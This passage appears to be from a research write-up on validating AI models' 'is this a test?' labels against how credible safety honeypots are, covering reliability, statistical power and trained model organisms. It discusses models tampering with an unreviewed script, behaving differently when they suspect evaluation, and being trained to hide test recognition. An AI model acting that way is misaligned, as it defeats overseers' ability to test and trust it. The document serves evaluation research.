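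Evaluators using auditing tools that can roll back a conversation must also decide which branches to count. Souly and colleagues report suspicion in the last branch, in any branch, and as an average over branches. If a model voices suspicion in the first two of three branches but not in the last, these figures are 0, 1 and two thirds, respectively. The simplest option for a validation study is to turn rollback off.

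### Cutting the transcript before the decision

A model that labels a finished run may call it a test to excuse what it did. Suppose that in 100 runs the coding agent believes the scene in 50 and deletes the line in 40 of those. When asked afterwards, it labels those 40 runs as tests and the other 60 as real. It has then labelled as tests 80% of the runs where it believed the scene and none of the runs where it doubted it. These labels are a worse guide than chance to what the agent believed during the run, even if it could have labelled the scene accurately before it acted.

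A leak can also make labels look better than they are. If the agent's reasoning contains the sentence "this may be a test", a copy of the agent that reads it will probably answer "evaluation". If the criterion for credibility is also based on that sentence, labels and credibility will agree because both come from the same words.

Evaluators can prevent most of this by scoring separate copies. They copy the agent's context just before the decision, delete its written reasoning from the copy, and put the probe question to the copy, while the original run continues without the question. In a related step, Li and colleagues used signs of misbehaviour to decide where to cut their records of real agents misbehaving. Clean honeypot runs contain no misbehaviour, so evaluators have to base the cut on the scene instead. In the tampering scene, they could cut every run once the agent has opened the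 script and read that nobody reviews changes to it, whatever the agent does next. An agent that never reads the configuration file never learns of the opportunity, so its run counts towards neither score.

Earlier actions can still reveal information, for instance if the agent has tested whether an outside server exists. Taking labels from one half of the runs and credibility from the other half keeps a single run's oddities from affecting both scores.

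Evaluators should ask each copy one question and publish the results for each question as well as the average. Claude Opus 4.6's answers gave a P(eval) of 0.60 on two of Li and colleagues' benchmarks when the question was about provenance, and at least 0.95 on the same transcripts when it was about authenticity. If only one such question predicts credibility, an average would hide that.

### Comparing honeypots within one model

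Evaluators should calculate the correlation separately for each model. Suppose one model answers "deployment" to about 70% of the questions on every honeypot and treats each honeypot as real in about 70% of runs, while a second model's figures are both about 20%. Pooling their results would produce a strong correlation, even though neither model's labels help predict which honeypots it finds more credible.

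With several models, a logistic regression can combine the results without this mistake:

log odds that *m* treats *s* as real = *b*ₘ + *c* × *L*(*m*, *s*) + *u*ₛ

Here *b*ₘ is the model's general readiness to believe a scene, and *u*ₛ is each honeypot's random deviation from what the labels predict. The main quantity to estimate is *c*, how much a higher labelling score raises the odds of belief. *Propensity Inference* used a similar regression but gave every combination of model and environment its own baseline. Those baselines suit a study of edits within an environment, but in a validation study they would absorb the differences between honeypots that the labels are supposed to predict.

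### Chance error in both scores

Neither score is exact, and chance error in either one weakens the correlation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between honeypots. The correlation that evaluators can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *L* × reliability of *C*)

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as about 0.47 (0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.5)). Evaluators might conclude that the labels are mediocre when most of the shortfall comes from too few runs.

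Using too few runs can easily give a reliability of 0.5. Suppose the honeypots' true credibility averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With five runs per honeypot, chance adds as much variance as the real differences between honeypots, so the reliability is 0.5. With 20 runs, the reliability is 0.8, and the expected correlation rises from 0.47 to 0.60.

In a real study, evaluators can estimate reliability by randomly splitting each honeypot's runs into two halves and correlating the halves across honeypots. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of all the runs together is 2*h*/(1 + *h*). For example, a correlation of one third gives a reliability of 0.5.

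Repeating the same question about the same transcript is too easy a test of whether labels are reliable. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) had a large Qwen model rate documents on three scales in five separate passes. The passes agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients above 0.99, but the paper warns that such consistency is not validity. A fairer estimate of reliability for honeypots would vary both the wording of the question and the run that produced the transcript.

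Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. Evaluators should publish both correlations, because anyone who uses the labels in practice will be using noisy ones. The division doesn't correct for errors that recur in every run, such as when a model regularly leaves obvious tests unmentioned.

### When every score is nearly the same

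A model that labels almost everything as a test gives evaluators little variation to analyse. Li and colleagues found that P(eval), averaged over three leading models, was above 0.83 on some of their benchmarks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest P(eval) on any single question was 0.90.

Suppose credibility falls by eight percentage points for every 0.1 rise in P(eval). It would then fall by 64 points across honeypots with scores from 0.1 to 0.9, which would be easy to detect. If the scores ranged only from 0.85 to 0.95, it would fall by eight points, while chance alone would move a credibility estimate from five runs by about 17 points in either direction.

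If *r* is the correlation in a varied set of honeypots, and *k* is the spread of labels in a narrow set divided by their spread in the varied one, the narrow set should show a correlation of

*rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

If *r* = 0.6 and the standard deviation shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06, then *k* is 0.2 and the correlation drops to 0.15, even though the relation between labels and credibility is the same in both sets.

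The criterion can have this problem too. For example, GPT-5 did not mention tests in Souly and colleagues' scenarios, so its mentions could not have been used to rank one honeypot above another. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, the original Qwen model wrote of an intention to evaluate it in 0% to 29.5% of the judged traces, depending on the dataset, so most of the scale was unused.

More realistic honeypots or pairwise comparisons may spread the labels out. Evaluators could also widen the range by adding absurd scenes that no model would believe, but this would make the labels look more predictive than they are. A high correlation across scenes ranging from obviously contrived villainy to routine office work doesn't show that evaluators can use the labels to choose between two careful drafts of the tampering scene.

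### How many honeypots

The usual target for a study is 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of a given size four times in five. For a correlation *r* and the usual 5% significance level, the number of honeypots required is about

(2.80/*z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

For *r* = 0.3, *z* is 0.31 and evaluators need about 85 honeypots. Here *r* is the observed correlation, after chance error has weakened it. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the reliabilities are again 0.7 and 0.5, evaluators should expect to observe 0.18, and they need nearly 250 honeypots. For the narrow set above, with its correlation of 0.15, they need about 355.

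Detecting a correlation is also not enough to show that the labels are useful. With 85 honeypots and an observed correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.48, so the labels could be nearly worthless or fairly useful.

Versions of the same story add less information than separate stories because they resemble one another. If both labels and credibility correlate at 0.5 between versions of one story, 20 stories in five versions each provide about as much information as 50 unrelated honeypots. Matching 85 unrelated honeypots would take about 34 stories in five versions each, or 170 honeypots. At 20 runs per honeypot, that is 3,400 runs per model. *Propensity Inference* collected far more samples than that, so the runs are affordable. For comparison, Manifund's *Benchmarking and comparing different evaluation awareness metrics*, a funding proposal that includes scenarios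 like Anthropic's blackmail test, estimated its computing costs at $5,500 to $10,500. Writing 34 distinct and believable stories is probably harder than running them.

### A worked example

In this invented example, evaluators have finished the study for one model, with 100 honeypots. They decided in advance to call a honeypot credible if the model treated it as real in at least 18 of 20 runs. They give each honeypot the label that the model chose for most of the questions.

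| Label | Credible | Not credible | Total | Share credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deployment" | 34 | 6 | 40 | 85% |
| "Evaluation" | 27 | 33 | 60 | 45% |
| All honeypots | 61 | 39 | 100 | 61% |

Before seeing a label, evaluators should put the chance that a honeypot is credible at 61%. A "deployment" label raises it to 85%, while an "evaluation" label lowers it only to 45%. The labels have some predictive validity, but a "deployment" label is more informative than an "evaluation" label. Out of every 100 honeypots, discarding those that the model labels "evaluation" would remove 27 of the 61 credible ones.

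The figures are also imprecise. Even if all 100 honeypots were unrelated, the 95% confidence intervals would be 71% to 93% for the "deployment" group and 33% to 58% for the "evaluation" group.

They would also change in a different collection of honeypots. Suppose only 20% of another team's honeypots are credible, and the model still labels 56% of credible honeypots and 15% of the others "deployment". A "deployment" label then raises the chance that a honeypot is credible from 20% to 48%, so most evaluators would still not rely on it.

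The labels' practical value depends on how much they change what we can conclude from a clean run. In the earlier example, the model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model has an 80% chance of tampering in a scene it believes. Suppose for simplicity that the model always believes a credible honeypot and never believes one that isn't credible. A clean run then lowers the probability of misalignment from 20% to 11% without a label, to 7% with the label "deployment", and to 14% with the label "evaluation". Labels that pass a validation study could still make only a modest difference to a safety case.

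### Whether labels add to simpler ratings

People can judge whether a scene looks realistic without questioning the model, so labelling scores should have to predict credibility better than people's ratings do. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 specialist participants rated the realism of test scenarios on a five-point scale, with five raters per scenario, and the average was 4.10. A high average supports the claim that the scenarios look realistic, but a validation study needs some honeypots to be rated higher than others, and it needs raters to agree on which ones. In *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, the three raters often disagreed.

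The same project found that scenarios with ethical content, such as harmful requests, looked less real to the models. Evaluators should therefore also have people rate how harmful each task looks. They can then predict credibility from the two human ratings and test whether adding the labels improves the prediction on held-out honeypots.

Adding labels to human realism ratings may improve predictions of credibility only slightly. Suppose that the labels and the ratings each correlate at 0.5 with credibility, and that they correlate at 0.8 with each other, as the early project reported for its agentic samples. The ratings alone would then explain 25% of the variation in credibility, and the two together would explain about 28%. Among honeypots that people rate as equally realistic, the labels would correlate with credibility at only 0.19, and evaluators would need about 210 honeypots to detect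 that correlation.

Evaluators should also estimate how reliable the human realism ratings are. Unreliable ratings would make the labels look better than they are, because evaluators can credit the labels with differences that any careful reader would have noticed.

### Convergent and discriminant checks

A correlation with the criterion doesn't show what the labels measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two further checks, which it traces to Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 work on psychological tests. Different measures of the same thing should correlate (convergent validity), and more strongly with each other than with measures of other things (discriminant validity).

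The table gives two invented patterns for how P(eval) might correlate with other measures across honeypots.

| | How often a judge picks the honeypot as the test in a pair | How often the model voices doubt when nobody asks | How harmful people say the task looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Pattern 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In both patterns, the two ways of asking for a label agree, but only the first pattern's labels also agree with what the model writes when it isn't asked for one. In the second pattern, the labels seem to measure how dangerous the task looks, so an evaluator who relied on them would choose the mildest honeypots instead of the most credible ones.

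Agreement between similar methods is weak evidence that labelling scores reflect honeypot credibility. In the early project, GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers correlated at about 0.9 with each other, more than either did with the human ratings. The two models could share an idea of what a test looks like but not use it while working on a task.

A discriminant check mainly has to rule out format, length and harmfulness as alternatives to credibility. Devbunova showed how to separate format from purpose by varying them independently, and honeypot designers can do the same by presenting one story both as a tidy ticket and as a rambling message from a colleague. Nayan and colleagues recommend checking three things before making any claim about evaluation awareness: that paired prompts mean the same thing, that the result holds in other formats, and that harmless control tasks show no effect.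 In their own control, which used identical copies of 120 harmless prompts, compliance differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.83. Evaluators could likewise enter some honeypots twice under different names. Any difference in labels or credibility between the copies would show how much noise the procedure itself produces.

### Models with a known response to tests

Nobody has confirmed sabotage by released models in these scenarios, so researchers could train a model to sabotage and use its tampering, rather than its written suspicion, to measure how often it treats a honeypot as real. For example, they could train an isolated model to tamper in 80% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it then tampered in 24% of its runs on one honeypot, it would have treated that honeypot as real in about 30% of them. The researchers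 could then check whether the model's labels rank the honeypots in the same order as its tampering rates.

Training the model this way would be difficult. Like Donnelly and colleagues' marker model, it might learn only to tell real transcripts from benchmark items. Training could also change how the model labels transcripts, so a result from the saboteur might not apply to the original model.

An existing model organism, which adds type hints in evaluations, could help with silent recognition. Donnelly and colleagues report that Montoya and colleagues (2026) found runs where it added the hints without writing any suspicion, partly by resampling its responses. Those runs come from coding work, as the tampering scene does. The model could label transcripts cut before the first type hint. If its labels predicted which runs would contain one, that would be some evidence that labels capture recognition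 the model doesn't put into words.

Evaluators can also use trained models to check whether the study works. They can train one model to act differently depending on whether it believes a situation is real. A sound study should find that this model's labels are related to its conduct, and if it doesn't, it probably has too few honeypots or too much noise. Evaluators can train another model to deny that it recognises tests, which should stop its labels from predicting credibility. If they can't distinguish its results from those of a model that finds the honeypots convincing, they can't assume that other models label honestly.

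### New models

A result for one model may not hold for its successor. Feng and colleagues measured how often three successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model, mentioned being tested while handling harmful requests. The rate was similar after the first two stages of training but much higher after the third, in which the model earns rewards for answers that can be checked automatically. The number of neurons linked to such remarks also rose. A single stage of training can therefore change how often a model mentions tests unasked, and its labels may not change in the same way. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the two moved in opposite directions.

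Publishing the honeypots can also spoil them. *Propensity Inference* found that a particular reasoning tag, common in published alignment tests, slightly affected the behaviour of the most capable group of models. The researchers take this as evidence that models learn to act differently when they see the tag. A model that has read about the tampering scene might recognise that specific scene without labelling unpublished scenes any differently. Evaluators should keep some honeypots private and write new ones for each study.

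Repeating the study at a smaller scale will detect only large changes. With 85 fresh honeypots for each of two models, a fall in the correlation from 0.50 to 0.24 would be barely statistically significant. Evaluators who cannot run a full study of a new model should treat its labels as unvalidated, even if the labels worked well for the previous one.

### Reporting a score in the meantime

Li and colleagues recommend reporting evaluation-awareness scores beside the results of safety tests. For a honeypot, the most useful score comes from having the model under test label that honeypot's own transcripts, cut off before the decision. A general AUROC can supplement this score but can't replace it. Readers also need the exact questions, the score for each one, and the same scores for real transcripts with similar stakes. If no such transcripts exist, the evaluators should say so.

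Evaluators should report unprompted suspicion separately and say how much of the model's reasoning they could read. If a model writes no doubts in 20 runs, its true rate of written doubt could still be as high as about 14%, and the result puts no limit on how often it recognises the honeypot without writing that down.

A report on the tampering scene might read: "When asked, the model labelled this scene an evaluation 35% of the time, and real coding sessions with similar access 30% of the time. In 20 runs, it wrote no doubts before the decision, and we could read its full reasoning. We have not tested whether its labels predict what it believes when nobody asks." These figures would not show that the model believed the scene in 65% of runs.
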